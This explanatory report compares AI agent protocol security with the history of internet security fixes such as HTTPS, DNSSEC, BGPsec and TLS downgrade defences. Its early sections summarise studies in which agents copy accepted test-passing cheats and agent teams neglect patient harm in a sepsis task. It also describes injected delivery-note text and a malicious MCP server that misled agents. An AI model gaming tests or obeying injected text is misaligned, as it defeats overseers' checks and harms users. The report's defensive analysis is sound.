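| An unlabelled cheat, with an honest agent's warning in the team chat | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, with the same warning | 82% |

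The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. Agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission to cheat. When single agents saw no cheat but read a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests was accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Agents can also learn from a cheat how to pass the test, which helps explain why many copied one the reviewer had rejected.

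After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' code. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. On one problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds, but only to 12% when the honest agents posted warnings. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

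The results therefore depend on the task, and also on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the figures don't show how often cheating would start in ordinary use. The results suggest that if the freight service accepted a false proof of delivery, other hauliers' agents that could see it might copy the method.

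### Diffusion of responsibility in agent teams

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that leave a problem for someone else. It compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, using five Claude models and usually about 30 runs of each arrangement.

One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. In the test, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis, and treating a patient cost $4,000 while discharging one cost $500. Even treating only the 27 patients needed to reach 95% would cost an average of $1,445 a patient, so the agents could not meet both goals.

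The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, involving a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the other models. An operator therefore can't use a model's general ability or its results on another task to predict how a team will behave.

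Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete system, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these three things less often than single agents. Across the five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, but only 4 points higher once the researchers adjusted for these behaviours. The model that read the transcripts knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced its judgements, and the link between the behaviours and the scores was weaker for the news recommender. Even so, the pattern fits a human problem in which each member of a group assumes somebody else will act.

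| Change to the team in the sepsis task | Average gain in cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points, not statistically significant |
| Written safety specification from the manager | 15 points |
| One programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system | 26 points |
| Both the specification and the safety lead | 32 points |

The safety lead could edit any part of the system. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems. Combining a lead with a specification also worked best on the news recommender, and a similar combination worked best on a set of consulting tasks.

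In the furniture maker's order, the warehouse checks permissions, the haulier finds a lorry and the subcontractor drives it. None of their agents is responsible for checking why forty chairs are going to an address the customer has never used. The furniture maker could appoint its own agent to check the whole order, but the other firms would have to agree to stop when that agent objected.

### Stopping an incident in progress

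Suppose the freight service learns that one haulier's delivery notes contain text that misleads other agents. Revoking the haulier's credentials stops new notes, but agents that have read the old ones may still act on them. The service also has to isolate the affected agents. It could suspend bookings from every agent that received a note, delete the notes from shared records and ask the operators to restart those agents without their conversation history.

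Vaid's results give this some support. Cheating mostly didn't carry over when a fresh agent took over with written notes, but agents could still copy a cheat that had been labelled as rejected. Vaid didn't test whether deleting the cheat would have worked better. The service should also warn competing booking services, or the haulier could switch providers, as McColo tried to do.

To find the affected agents, the service needs audit records of which messages each agent received before it acted. Records of tool descriptions and model versions would help investigators work out why an agent acted as it did. Both ends should keep copies, because a malicious server like the Postmark impostor could falsify its own. These records will contain customers' data, so the firms have to restrict who can read them and decide when to delete them.

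A circuit breaker is software that stops requests when something goes wrong, then lets a few through later to test whether the problem has ended. Most circuit breakers count errors or slow replies, so they help against overload but not against valid messages that do harm. The freight service would have to count outcomes instead. For example, it could suspend a haulier if customers disputed at least five of its last 20 deliveries.

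If customers dispute 40% of a faulty haulier's deliveries, this rule would catch it in 95% of batches of 20. It would also suspend a good haulier with a 5% dispute rate in about one batch in 390. With 20 good hauliers that each make 20 deliveries a day, the service would wrongly suspend one about every 19 days. The service should therefore give a suspended haulier the evidence and have a person hear its appeal quickly. But a person can't approve every suspension in advance if agents act too fast, and overwhelmed human oversight is one of the failures Reid and colleagues examine.

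Firms could also share incident reports. This works better for a bad software package, which has a name and a version number, than for misleading text, which an attacker can reword. A rival could submit false reports, so a shared list of suspect agents would need the safeguards that Lewis and Sergeant recommend for email.

### Whether model updates make agents easier to secure

Agents are easier to protect than people in two respects. A developer can train a model once to recognise a new kind of attack and update every agent that uses it, whereas a company has to train each employee to recognise a new kind of phishing, and some will forget. The developer can also try thousands of attacks on the model before release, which no company could do to its employees.

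But each update can also bring new weaknesses, and the two studies of agent groups show how large the changes could be. When agents could see one cheat that had been accepted, 96% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, compared with 58% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents. Earlier safety results may not hold after a switch from one model to the other, so an operator should rerun its tests before switching, on teams as well as single agents, and keep the old version available in case the new one does worse.

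Updates therefore help most against attacks that developers already know about. They also make it harder for an operator to rely on past experience, and that experience matters more when an attack is unfamiliar.

### When many agents share one model

The internet has long had trouble with attacks that work on every copy of the same program. Agents built on the same model may also respond to the same text in the same way. Suppose an attacker sends a misleading delivery note to all 20 firms in the freight service, and each agent has a 5% chance of obeying it.

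| | Agents respond independently | All agents respond alike |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms misled | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one firm is misled | 64% | 5% |
| Chance that ten or more are misled | About 1 in 90 million | 5% |

Real agents fall somewhere between these cases, because firms give the same model different instructions and tools. Using several models makes it less likely that all the agents will fail at once, but it also gives the attacker more chances to find one that fails. It makes sense if the firms can cope with one bad booking but not with twenty at once, but not if a single misled agent can expose everyone's data.

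An AI reviewer does not always make the same mistakes as workers that run on the same model. In Vaid's experiment, the reviewer and the workers all used GPT-5.6 Luna, yet the reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Giving a model a different job can evidently change what it detects. An operator should still test a reviewer on the attacks that fooled the workers, because the reviewer may miss them too.

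## Getting a security fix adopted

A developer can update a model for every agent that uses it, but each operator of software that follows a protocol decides when to install a fix. On the internet, many operators took decades to install fixes that already worked, and some still have not.

The table compares seven such fixes with congestion control, which spread quickly. IPv6 exists mainly to provide more addresses and is not a security fix, but it met the same obstacles. DNSSEC adds signatures to DNS records so that a resolver can detect a forged address.

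| Fix | Specified | Latest adoption figure | Who pays | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion control | 1988 | In the main software about two years after the first collapse | A few operating system developers | Whoever installs it, and others on the same path |
| HTTPS | 2000 | Nearly 97% to over 99% of Chrome's visits to public sites, depending on the device | Website owners | Their visitors |
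| DNSSEC | 2005 | Under 10% | Domain owners and registries | Users whose resolvers check signatures |
| IPv6 | 1998 | About 50% of users | Networks and websites | Networks that cannot get enough older addresses |
| RPKI | 2012 | 60% of routes have a valid ROA | Address holders, and networks that check routes | Address holders and anyone sending them traffic |
| BGPsec | 2017 | No figure, but few operators | Every network on a path | Users of paths where every network takes part |
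| Source address filtering | 2000 | 74% of tested networks block forged IPv4 packets | The network that filters | Flood victims on other networks |
| DMARC | 2015 | No comparable figure; 56.5% of domains have an SPF list | Domain owners and mailbox providers | Domain owners and people who receive email |

The HTTPS figures come from *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), and those for DNSSEC and IPv6 come from Bucknall and colleagues. The column mixes visits, users, routes, networks and domains, so it shows only roughly how far each fix has spread.

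Unlike most of the other fixes, congestion control needed work from only a few developers, helped senders immediately, and worked with unchanged receivers, none of which is true of BGPsec.

### Practical costs and weak incentives

Bucknall and colleagues divide the obstacles into practical and economic ones. Practical obstacles, such as a high price or a risk of disruption, keep operators who want a fix from adopting it, while economic obstacles leave operators with little reason to want it. Bucknall and colleagues draw on Anderson and Moore's 2006 review, *The Economics of Information Security*, which argued that "incentives are becoming as important as technical design in achieving dependability".

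DNSSEC faced both a practical problem and an incentive problem. The DNS root signs the key for ".com", ".com" signs the key for each domain below it, and each domain signs its own records, so a resolver that knows the root's key can check the whole chain. In 2006 the company that ran ".com" probably lacked the memory to hold signatures for all 40 million names, according to *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006). Engineers were already solving the practical problem by changing the standard so that ".com" had to sign records only for domains that used DNSSEC. The incentive problem was harder. Signing a domain protects only users whose resolvers check signatures, and checking signatures protects users only when they visit signed domains, so domain owners and resolver operators each had reason to wait for the other.

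A device that has only IPv6 cannot exchange packets directly with one that has only IPv4. This practical obstacle creates the economic one, because an early adopter must keep running both protocols and so pays for the new system without saving the cost of the old one.

Network operators who don't filter source addresses mostly lack an incentive to do so. They blame a lack of time and expertise, which is a practical obstacle, but they usually find time for work their own customers would notice.

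Security is harder to sell when people already use an insecure version of a protocol. Bucknall and colleagues point out that buyers may compare the price of security with what they pay now, and refuse a price they would have accepted if no insecure version existed.

### The adoption threshold

Ozment and Schechter model how adoption starts. User *i* incurs a fixed cost *c<sub>i</sub>* to adopt a fix and receives a benefit *b<sub>i</sub>*(*A*), which depends on the set *A* of users who have adopted it, including *i*. The benefit never falls as the set grows. Users can see what others have done and adopt instantly, so each one waits until *b<sub>i</sub>*(*A*) is greater than *c<sub>i</sub>*. If no user would gain by adopting alone, nobody starts, even if everyone would gain by adopting together. Ozment and Schechter call this a bootstrapping problem.

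Suppose the 20 firms in the freight service can each install software that encrypts messages between their agents. Installation costs a firm 10. The software is worth 6 to a firm that uses it alone and 0.4 more for each other firm that has it, so the benefit with *k* other adopters is 6 + 0.4*k*.

The first firm to install encryption would lose 4, so none does. A firm breaks even if ten others have already installed it and gains if more have. If all 20 install it, each receives 13.6 and is 3.6 better off than before. The firms could therefore stay indefinitely at no encryption or full encryption, depending only on how they start.

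Ozment and Schechter list several ways to get past the threshold. In this example, they would work as follows.

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Free tools cut the cost from 10 to 5 | The first firm gains 1, and all 20 adopt |
| The software comes with a route planner worth 5 | The first firm gains 1, and all 20 adopt |
| Twelve firms agree to adopt together | Each gains 0.4 at once, and the other eight follow |
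| A large customer requires eleven firms to adopt | Those eleven break even, and the other nine follow |
| A large customer requires five firms to adopt | Each of the five loses 2.4, and nobody follows |

A fix can also spread one organisation at a time. SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers securely, succeeded this way. An administrator could switch all of a company's machines to SSH and get nearly the full benefit, even if no other company switched. The new command also worked much like the ones it replaced, so switching took little effort.

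Authentication is harder to start deploying than encryption. A receiver that gets an unsigned message often cannot tell whether the message is forged or comes from an honest firm that hasn't adopted signatures. Accepting unsigned messages lets an attacker leave the signature off, but rejecting them cuts the receiver off from every firm that doesn't sign its messages.

Suppose the freight firms' new software signs messages instead of encrypting them, and that an adopter loses business worth 0.5 for each firm whose unsigned messages it rejects. If the software costs 10 to adopt, a firm now breaks even only after 15 others have adopted it. Free tools that cut the cost to 5 are no longer enough to start adoption, because the first firm would still lose 8.5.

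The remedy is to let receivers find out which senders always sign. A DMARC record with `p=reject` does this for email, and an SSH program keeps a record of servers that have proved their identity before. The freight service could keep a list of firms that always sign and reject unsigned messages only when they name one of those firms as the sender. Adopters would then lose no business, and free tools would be enough to start adoption again.

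The model does not fit source address filtering. A network benefits from other networks' filters whether or not it filters its own traffic, so it has no more reason to filter when others do. Adoption therefore has no threshold after which it spreads on its own, and the pressure to filter has to come from outside.

Ozment and Schechter expected that government requirements, bundled uses and subsidised software would together bring DNSSEC to everyone who could benefit from it, though they did not know how soon. Twenty years later, adoption is still below 10%. HTTPS probably removed much of the reason to adopt it, because an attacker who sends a browser to a false address still needs a valid certificate for the site. Domain owners can also publish the records for the email checks in DNS without waiting for DNSSEC signatures. Their model takes the benefit of a fix as an input, so it could not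 have predicted that other fixes would reduce the benefit of DNSSEC.

### What partial deployment of secure routing adds

A security fix that works well once everyone has adopted it may do little before then. *BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira, 2013) measured this for path security, the kind of protection BGPsec provides, by simulating attacks on a map of 39,056 networks. In the simulations, every network already used origin validation, so the attacker could not claim to own the target's addresses and instead pretended to be directly connected to the target.

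Without any path security, at least 60% of networks kept using a genuine route, averaged over all pairs of attacker and target. Routers tend to prefer shorter paths, and the attacker's false path was one step longer than the target's own announcement.

Networks still had to accept unsigned routes, so the result depended on how they ranked a secure route against a cheaper or shorter one. The table combines the simulations with a survey of 100 operators, some of whom did not answer the question.

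| How a network ranks security | Operators who would choose this | Most that path security could add |
|---|---|---|
| Above cost and path length | 10% | About 40 percentage points |
| Below cost but above path length | 20% | 29 points |
| Below both | 41% | 15 points |

These are upper limits for any set of adopters, and smaller deployments fell well short of them. When half of all networks took part, the gain was about 24 points if they ranked security first and much smaller under either of the other rankings. In another simulation, about a fifth of all networks took part. These were the 13 largest networks and those of their customers that have no customers of their own. Under the two more popular rankings, the share of attacks on those adopters that failed rose by less than 0.2 points.

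Downgrade attacks, in which a network abandons a secure route for a false one, caused most of the lost protection. In one example, a web hosting company had a secure route to the carrier Level 3 but had to pay for traffic on it. The attacker's false route came through a peer that carried traffic for free. The company switched to the false route because it ranked cost above security.

A network that adopted path security could even harm others. A provider might switch to a longer route because it was secure, and a customer without path security might then prefer the attacker's shorter route.

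The map dates from 2012 and the study simulated only one kind of attack. But the trends held when Lychev and colleagues added more than 550,000 links that the map might have missed. Suchara, Avramopoulos and Rexford (2007) had similarly found that an idealised system that recognised every false route gave good protection only in limited circumstances if some networks didn't use it.

Origin validation works better than BGPsec in partial deployment, because BGPsec needs every network on the path to take part. A contributor to the NANOG mailing list argued in 2023 that the whole internet would benefit even if only the biggest networks dropped invalid routes. When a large network drops a route, the networks that depend on that network for their routes never receive it.

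The furniture maker's agent could make the same mistake as the hosting company. If it used a haulier's signature only to choose between equal quotes, an impostor could win the job by quoting a euro less. Before comparing prices, the agent should reject any haulier that fails the identity check.

### Planning for the years in between

Lychev and colleagues recommend that all networks rank security the same way, because inconsistent rankings can leave routes stuck in an unintended state after a link fails and recovers. They also found that the 85% of networks with no customers of their own could use a lighter version of path security without weakening overall protection. These networks would sign their own announcements but not check anyone else's. The freight service could ask small firms to sign their requests and do all the checking itself.

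*What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (RFC 5218; Thaler and Aboba, 2008) gives more general advice. A new protocol should meet a real need, and people should be able to deploy it gradually. It does best when those who have to install or configure it also gain the most from it, which is largely true of congestion control but not of source address filtering.

RFC 8170, which the Internet Architecture Board published in 2017, gives advice on moving from an old protocol to a new one. Designers should find out what people already use, explain each party's incentive to change, and divide the transition into phases. They should also decide how to measure progress and what to do if it stalls. MCP shows why they need a plan for stalled progress. Its November 2025 version introduced a safer registration method but kept the old one as a fallback. Without a date or a level of use at which the fallback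 ends, developers can keep using the old method indefinitely.

### How HTTPS spread

HTTPS encrypts web traffic and lets a browser check that it has reached the right site. Without it, anyone on the network path can read or change a page. Netscape developed the underlying encryption in the mid-1990s.

Card companies such as Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, which made it common on shopping and banking sites, but few other sites adopted it. According to Ozment and Schechter, fewer than 300,000 HTTPS certificates existed in 2006, when ".com" alone had 40 million names. A certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000, and encryption used a lot of a server's computing power. The card companies' requirement resembles the example in which a large customer requires only five firms to adopt.

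Owners who paid for HTTPS also got less protection than they might have expected. Browsers still tried unencrypted HTTP first, and the site then redirected them to HTTPS. An attacker could intercept that first request and keep the visitor on an unencrypted page. Visitors had to notice that the encryption was missing, and most did not.

Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015 and attacked the practical costs. It issues certificates free of charge, and software does nearly all the work:

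1. The website's server creates a key and asks for a certificate for shop.example.
2. Let's Encrypt sends a random value, which the server publishes at an agreed address on the site.
3. Let's Encrypt fetches the value to confirm that whoever asked for the certificate controls the site.
4. The server installs the certificate and repeats the process before it expires.

The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. Browser makers increased the pressure on websites in stages. In 2018 Chrome began labeling every HTTP page "Not Secure", and in 2021 it began trying HTTPS first when a user typed an address. In 2022 it added an optional setting that asks for permission before opening an HTTP page. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google turned this setting on by default for public sites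 in October 2026.

DeBlasio and colleagues explain that the label was too weak because people often overlooked it and it appeared only after the browser had made the insecure connection. It never appeared when an HTTP address immediately redirected to an HTTPS one. But they say the label was the strongest warning a browser could give while HTTP was still common, because anything stronger would have disrupted people's browsing.

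By 2025 Google could use a stronger warning without interrupting most users often. In a trial that year, the median user saw fewer than one permission request a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. As adoption of a fix rises, refusing those who have not adopted it causes less disruption, so a gatekeeper can start with a mild penalty and make it harsher later.

### Which remedy made the difference

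Thompson and colleagues report that HTTPS carried about 30% to 45% of visits in Chrome in 2015 and 95% to 99% by around 2020. The three remedies overlapped during those years, so we cannot tell from the overall rise how much each contributed.

Chrome did not label all HTTP pages until 2018, so that label cannot have caused the early rise in HTTPS use. Chromium Blog's *Here's to more HTTPS on the web!* (November 2016) reported that more than half of the pages loaded in Chrome on desktop computers already used HTTPS. Some site owners may have switched because they expected warnings.

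Let's Encrypt had been open for less than a year and may not explain much of the early rise. A few large sites account for a large share of page loads, and their owners could easily afford certificates. Most smaller sites still did not support HTTPS in 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues. The federal rule probably had little direct effect, because government sites are a small part of the web.

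Google's 2025 figures suggest that browser warnings achieve little when the fix is hard to obtain. Linux users made 84% of their visits over HTTPS that year, but nearly 97% of their visits to public sites. The difference comes from private addresses such as 192.168.0.1, which many home routers use. Nobody owns such an address exclusively, so Let's Encrypt cannot confirm who controls it. Chrome labelled private sites "Not Secure" too, yet they lagged far behind. However, private sites are also harder to attack from outside, so their owners had less reason to change.

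Free certificates and the label were not enough either, and the move to HTTPS nearly stopped after 2020. Google contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP visits and found that many could have switched without much difficulty but had never considered it. A stronger warning may get these companies' attention because their visitors will notice it.

A study of small websites could better separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the warnings. Some hosting companies installed free certificates automatically for all their customers, while others left it to each customer. The study could compare similar sites at the two kinds of company, before and after the 2018 warning label was introduced.

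### Secure defaults and registry checks for agents

The official MCP development kits could spread secure settings as well as overload handling. Financial Cryptography's *H3* (2007) argued that a protocol should have a single, secure mode, and blamed the low use of encrypted email on software that made people turn encryption on themselves. The kits could turn on MCP's optional authorization by default for remote servers and let developers turn it off only with an explicit setting.

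Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the kits also alert users when an agent connects to an unverified server. The kits should go further and block the connection, because people missed Chrome's passive label even while looking at the page, and nobody may be watching an agent at work. Operators should be able to approve exceptions in advance.

A shared kit can spread a weakness just as quickly. In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported a problem with the way MCP software starts servers on the user's computer. The client reads a command from a configuration file and passes it to the operating system without checking it, so an attacker who can alter the file can run any program. The official kits contain this behaviour, so software built on them inherits it.

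One proposed fix would have let clients start only verified servers that come with a manifest, a file describing what to run. Anthropic replied that MCP relies on configuration files being trustworthy, so the application's developer must protect them. The fix would also have stopped every existing local server from starting until its developer published a manifest. Server developers would have had to do this work, mostly for the benefit of users.

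A registry could require checks before it lists a server. The official MCP registry has postponed source-code scanning and protection against tool poisoning to a later version. Bucknall and colleagues propose free, automated scanning and certification, in a role similar to Let's Encrypt's. But Let's Encrypt has a simpler task, checking whether somebody controls a domain. A scanner cannot prove that code is harmless. For example, the line that made the Postmark impostor copy every email would have looked normal in some email programs. A registry would do better to certify things that software can check reliably, such as who published the server and whether its authorization passes a standard set of tests.

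Developers can also publish servers outside a registry, as the Postmark impostor's developer did. A registry's requirements will therefore have little effect unless agents refuse servers it does not list.

### Refusal, procurement and liability

Large agent platforms could refuse to connect to insecure servers, much as Gmail rejects unauthenticated mail. A platform might announce a date after which its agents will stop using MCP's old registration method. Developers who wanted to reach the platform's users would then have to switch, even if other developers didn't.

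Browsers can give websites little notice of a security change. In December 2026, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that Chrome would stop trusting certificate issuers' keys that use P-256, a common signature method, from 15 March 2027. The change is part of a move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. Affected websites have just over three months to replace their certificates, and visitors to those that don't will see a full-page warning.

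Google had already contacted every issuer with an affected key. A platform that depends on thousands of small server developers could not reach them all as easily, and many of them might have abandoned their software. The platform would probably have to start with warnings, then refuse new servers that used the old method, and finally refuse existing ones.

Governments and large companies could write security requirements into their contracts. If a public agency bought only agents that reject unsigned Agent Cards, suppliers might add the same check to the version they sell to everyone, since maintaining two versions costs more. The card companies' rule on HTTPS shows the limit of this approach, because it changed the merchants it covered but gave other sites no reason to follow. A procurement rule works better if it covers enough buyers to pass the threshold, or if it pays for tools that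 others can use.

Liability would make operators pay for harm that now falls on others. Suppose each of the 20 freight firms without encryption has a 5% chance a year of a breach that costs its customers 100. If the firm had to pay, its expected liability would be 5 a year, and avoiding it would raise the benefit of being the first adopter from 6 to 11. This is more than the adoption cost of 10, so adoption would start. But if customers could trace only one breach in five to the firm responsible, the expected liability would be 1 and the benefit would be 7, which is less than the adoption cost.

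Liability therefore depends on good records of who did what. It also fails when the responsible party disappears, as the developer of the Postmark impostor could. A court might then hold the firm that installed the tool liable. That would encourage firms to check their tools, but it could ruin a small firm that had been reasonably careful.

These measures help only once a fix exists. Bucknall and colleagues note that the specification still lacks many critical security features, and that some weaknesses of agents have no robust technical solution.

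### Few vendors and fast growth

A few companies develop the main models, agent applications and MCP kits, so agent protocols could change much faster than the internet did. MCP added authorization in March 2025 and replaced its preferred registration method eight months later. Bucknall and colleagues accept that concentrated control might help security, because a few people could make it a priority for everyone.

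The paper nevertheless treats the internet's difficulties as a lower bound on what agent protocols could face. Each new MCP server adds to the work of replacing an insecure method. The paper does not show that MCP already has a serious backlog of security problems, only that the conditions for one exist.

Examples from agent protocols suggest that adoption of a fix depends on who has to act. A few vendors can quickly add a warning to their applications or a new method to the specification, but removing an old method that quickly would cut off servers whose developers have not updated them. MCP could publish a new client registration method within months, but it kept the old one. Manifests for local servers would have required every server's developer to act.

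Vendors should therefore make most of their fast changes early, before many servers depend on a weak method. When they publish a replacement, they could also stop the kits from creating new servers that use the old method. The number of servers still to convert would then shrink as developers updated or retired them, even while the protocol kept growing.

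## Changing a protocol that is already in use

Even operators who want a change cannot all install it at the same moment. Until they all have, updated software must exchange messages with older software. There are four main ways to manage this.

| Method | How it works | Internet example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag day | Everyone switches on an agreed date | The ARPANET's move to TCP/IP | Anyone who is not ready loses contact |
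| Version negotiation | The two sides choose a version that both support | TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS | Faulty software rejects the new version, or an attacker forces the old one |
| Optional extension | A sender adds a field that receivers may ignore | New header fields in email | Some systems reject the field, so nobody can rely on it |
| Parallel operation | Old and new run side by side | IPv4 and IPv6 | The old version stays in use, with its weaknesses |

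### The ARPANET's flag day

The ARPANET first ran on the Network Control Program (NCP), which could not handle the radio and satellite networks that the Defense Department was building. *NCP/TCP transition plan* (Postel, 1981) set out how to replace it with TCP/IP by 1 January 1983. Hosts with only NCP could not communicate with hosts with only TCP, so the plan provided relay hosts that ran both. To copy a file between the two kinds of host, a user moved it to a relay and then to its destination.

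Every organisation had to start converting its hosts by January 1982, and the last was due to finish that November. The old and new protocols had therefore run in parallel for more than a year before the flag day. Bucknall and colleagues report that NCP went out of service permanently on the planned date.

Postel estimated the load on the relays by multiplying the number of NCP-only hosts by the number of TCP-only hosts. By his figures, which he called speculative, the load would peak in September 1982 at 85 × 45, or 3,825. If the original 200 hosts had split evenly between the protocols, it would have been 100 × 100, or 10,000. His estimate was lower because some hosts would add TCP but keep NCP until the last day, and so need no relay. If the 20 freight firms changed their booking format, each should keep accepting the old format until all of them had converted.

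The Defense Department could set a flag day, a date for everyone to switch protocols, on a network of about 250 hosts that it paid for. Nobody has that power over the whole internet, but a flag day can still work if nearly everyone has already changed. Some DNS servers failed on queries that used EDNS, an extension mechanism, so resolvers retried without it. In 2019, DNS developers removed this workaround together. Thomson and Pauly (2021), in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, report that this took an enormous coordination effort, and that most clients lost access to a small number of servers and the names they served.

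### Downgrade attacks on version negotiation

Transport Layer Security (TLS) replaced an older protocol called SSL. Until TLS 1.3, a client opened a connection by sending the number of the newest version it supported, and the server replied with the newest version that both had. The numbers continue those of SSL 3.0:

```
Client offers:    3.3   (TLS 1.2)
Server chooses:   3.1   (TLS 1.0)
```

When browsers introduced TLS 1.2, some older servers disconnected on receiving its version number, 3.3, instead of choosing a lower one. Too many sites had this fault for browser makers to ignore it. According to Sullivan's *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet*, most browsers retried failed connections with TLS 1.1, then TLS 1.0 and finally SSL 3.0.

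A browser could not tell a faulty server from an attacker interrupting the connection, so an attacker could push two up-to-date machines down to SSL 3.0 by causing a few failures. This is a downgrade attack, which makes two parties use a weaker option than the best one they share. It seemed a minor problem until October 2014, when Bodo Möller published POODLE, a way to read data that SSL 3.0 had encrypted. Very few connections normally used SSL 3.0, but the browsers' retries exposed most of the web.

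Browser makers quickly removed SSL 3.0, and this broke few sites. A second remedy had the client mark any connection that was a retry with an older version, so that a server supporting a newer version than the client offered could recognise the attack and disconnect. This worked only if both the client and the server had installed it. Firefox stopped making these retries in 2015 and Chrome stopped in 2016. The current TLS 1.3 standard, Rescorla (2026), recommends against them.

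Agent software can have the same weakness even without version numbers. If the furniture maker's client sends a signed order and gets an error, a developer might be tempted to have the client resend the order unsigned. Anyone who can cause an error could then make the client send an unsigned order.

### How TLS 1.3 came to resemble TLS 1.2

The designers of TLS 1.3 assumed that developers had fixed version negotiation after the POODLE attack. But in internet scans, over 3% of servers disconnected when a client offered version 3.4, the protocol's internal number for TLS 1.3. David Benjamin of Google proposed that clients keep sending 3.3, the number for TLS 1.2, and list the versions they really supported in an extension, which older servers would ignore. The designers adopted his proposal, and most servers accepted the change.

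In February 2017 Chrome and Firefox tried TLS 1.3 with some of their users, and many connections still failed (Sullivan gives the share that succeeded). The cause was middleboxes, devices between client and server that inspect or filter traffic, often in company or mobile networks. Some of them required fields that TLS 1.3 had dropped. The designers put several of these fields back, with dummy or empty contents, so that the opening messages looked like TLS 1.2.

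| Test | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, February 2017 | 97.8% | 96.1% |
| Chrome, February 2017 | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Firefox, with the old fields restored | 98.42% | 98.37% |
| Chrome, with the old fields restored | 98.6% | 98.8% |

The size of the original problem is uncertain. Rescorla (2017), in *Update on TLS 1.3 Middlebox Issues*, put the extra failures at about 1.5% for Firefox and 3.4% for Chrome, while Facebook saw hardly any, but the companies had tested different users in different ways. Restoring the fields clearly solved most of the problem without affecting the cryptography. Nearly a decade later, the TLS 1.3 standard still describes how to imitate TLS 1.2.

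Middleboxes also delayed a defence against downgrades. According to the Chromium project, Chrome 72 applied TLS 1.3's downgrade protection only to connections with publicly trusted certificates. Companies' inspection devices use private certificates, and some needed an update first.

Engineers call this loss of flexibility ossification. A protocol ossifies when deployed systems reject anything unfamiliar, even if the specification allows it. Middlebox developers often test against the traffic they see, so a field that never changes in practice looks like a constant to them. Nothing fails until a new version appears, so they get no warning of the mistake. Replacing the faulty devices may then take years.

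MCP gateways could cause the same trouble. If a gateway's developer tests it only against this year's tool calls, it may block next year's.

An extension is easier to deploy if its failure does no harm. Thomson and Pauly compare two additions to TCP. Multipath TCP lets a connection use several paths, and falls back to ordinary TCP if a middlebox blocks the extension. TCP Fast Open sends data sooner, but a very small number of paths that did not tolerate it were enough to prevent its deployment. Ossification is also why domain owners publish their lists for SPF, the email check, in DNS as general-purpose text records. It would have taken years before anyone could rely on a new record type.

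### Keeping a protocol changeable

One countermeasure is to send unfamiliar values routinely. *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020) reserves values such as 0x2A2A that will never have a meaning. A client using GREASE adds a random one to its list of supported versions, extensions or encryption methods. A correct server ignores it and chooses something else from the list. A faulty server fails at once, while its developer can still fix it easily. The client should not then retry without the value, because that would hide the fault.

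GREASE tests only whether a server ignores a value, not whether a real extension will work. In December 2017 engineers found that some printers rejected TLS 1.3 because their software already used extension number 40 for an experiment, and TLS 1.3 used that number for something else. A developer can also defeat GREASE by writing code that recognises and filters out its reserved values.

Encryption deals with middleboxes by hiding fields from them. QUIC, a newer transport protocol that carries much web traffic in place of TCP, encrypts most of its control information and protects it from modification. Its designers also published a short list of features that will stay the same in every version, so that developers of network equipment know what they can rely on. Encryption would help MCP less, because a gateway has to read tool calls to check them. Even without middleboxes, software at either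 end can reject a new feature, and Thomson and Pauly say this software is most often to blame.

They consider regular use the most reliable protection. Email and web software encounters new header fields all the time, so it has to ignore the ones it does not understand. They also recommend a few extension points that serve many purposes, because developers can neglect a specialised one until it stops working. MCP's `_meta` block is promising in this respect because every request now includes it.

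The official MCP kits could apply GREASE there by adding a meaningless capability to some requests. The server's software should discard it before the model sees it, because a test value could change an agent's behaviour instead of revealing a fault. In the resource-sharing experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 refused a third of requests that contained an unexplained random number.

### Whether to accept malformed messages

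Internet engineers long followed the robustness principle, "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". It helped early software work together despite bugs and unclear specifications. In *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, Thomson and Schinazi (2023) argue that tolerating faulty input damages a protocol over time. If receivers accept a mistake, its sender never learns of it and other developers may copy it, until eventually every new receiver has to accept it too.

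A specification can't keep a protocol easy to change if deployed software doesn't follow it. Some TLS servers disconnected when a client's opening message ended with an empty extension, even though the specification allowed it. Clients therefore had to follow an unwritten rule to put a non-empty extension last.

Thomson and Schinazi recommend that a receiver reject faulty input with an error that helps the sender's developer fix the fault. If the receiver gets a valid extension it does not recognize, they say it should follow a published rule for handling unknown extensions.

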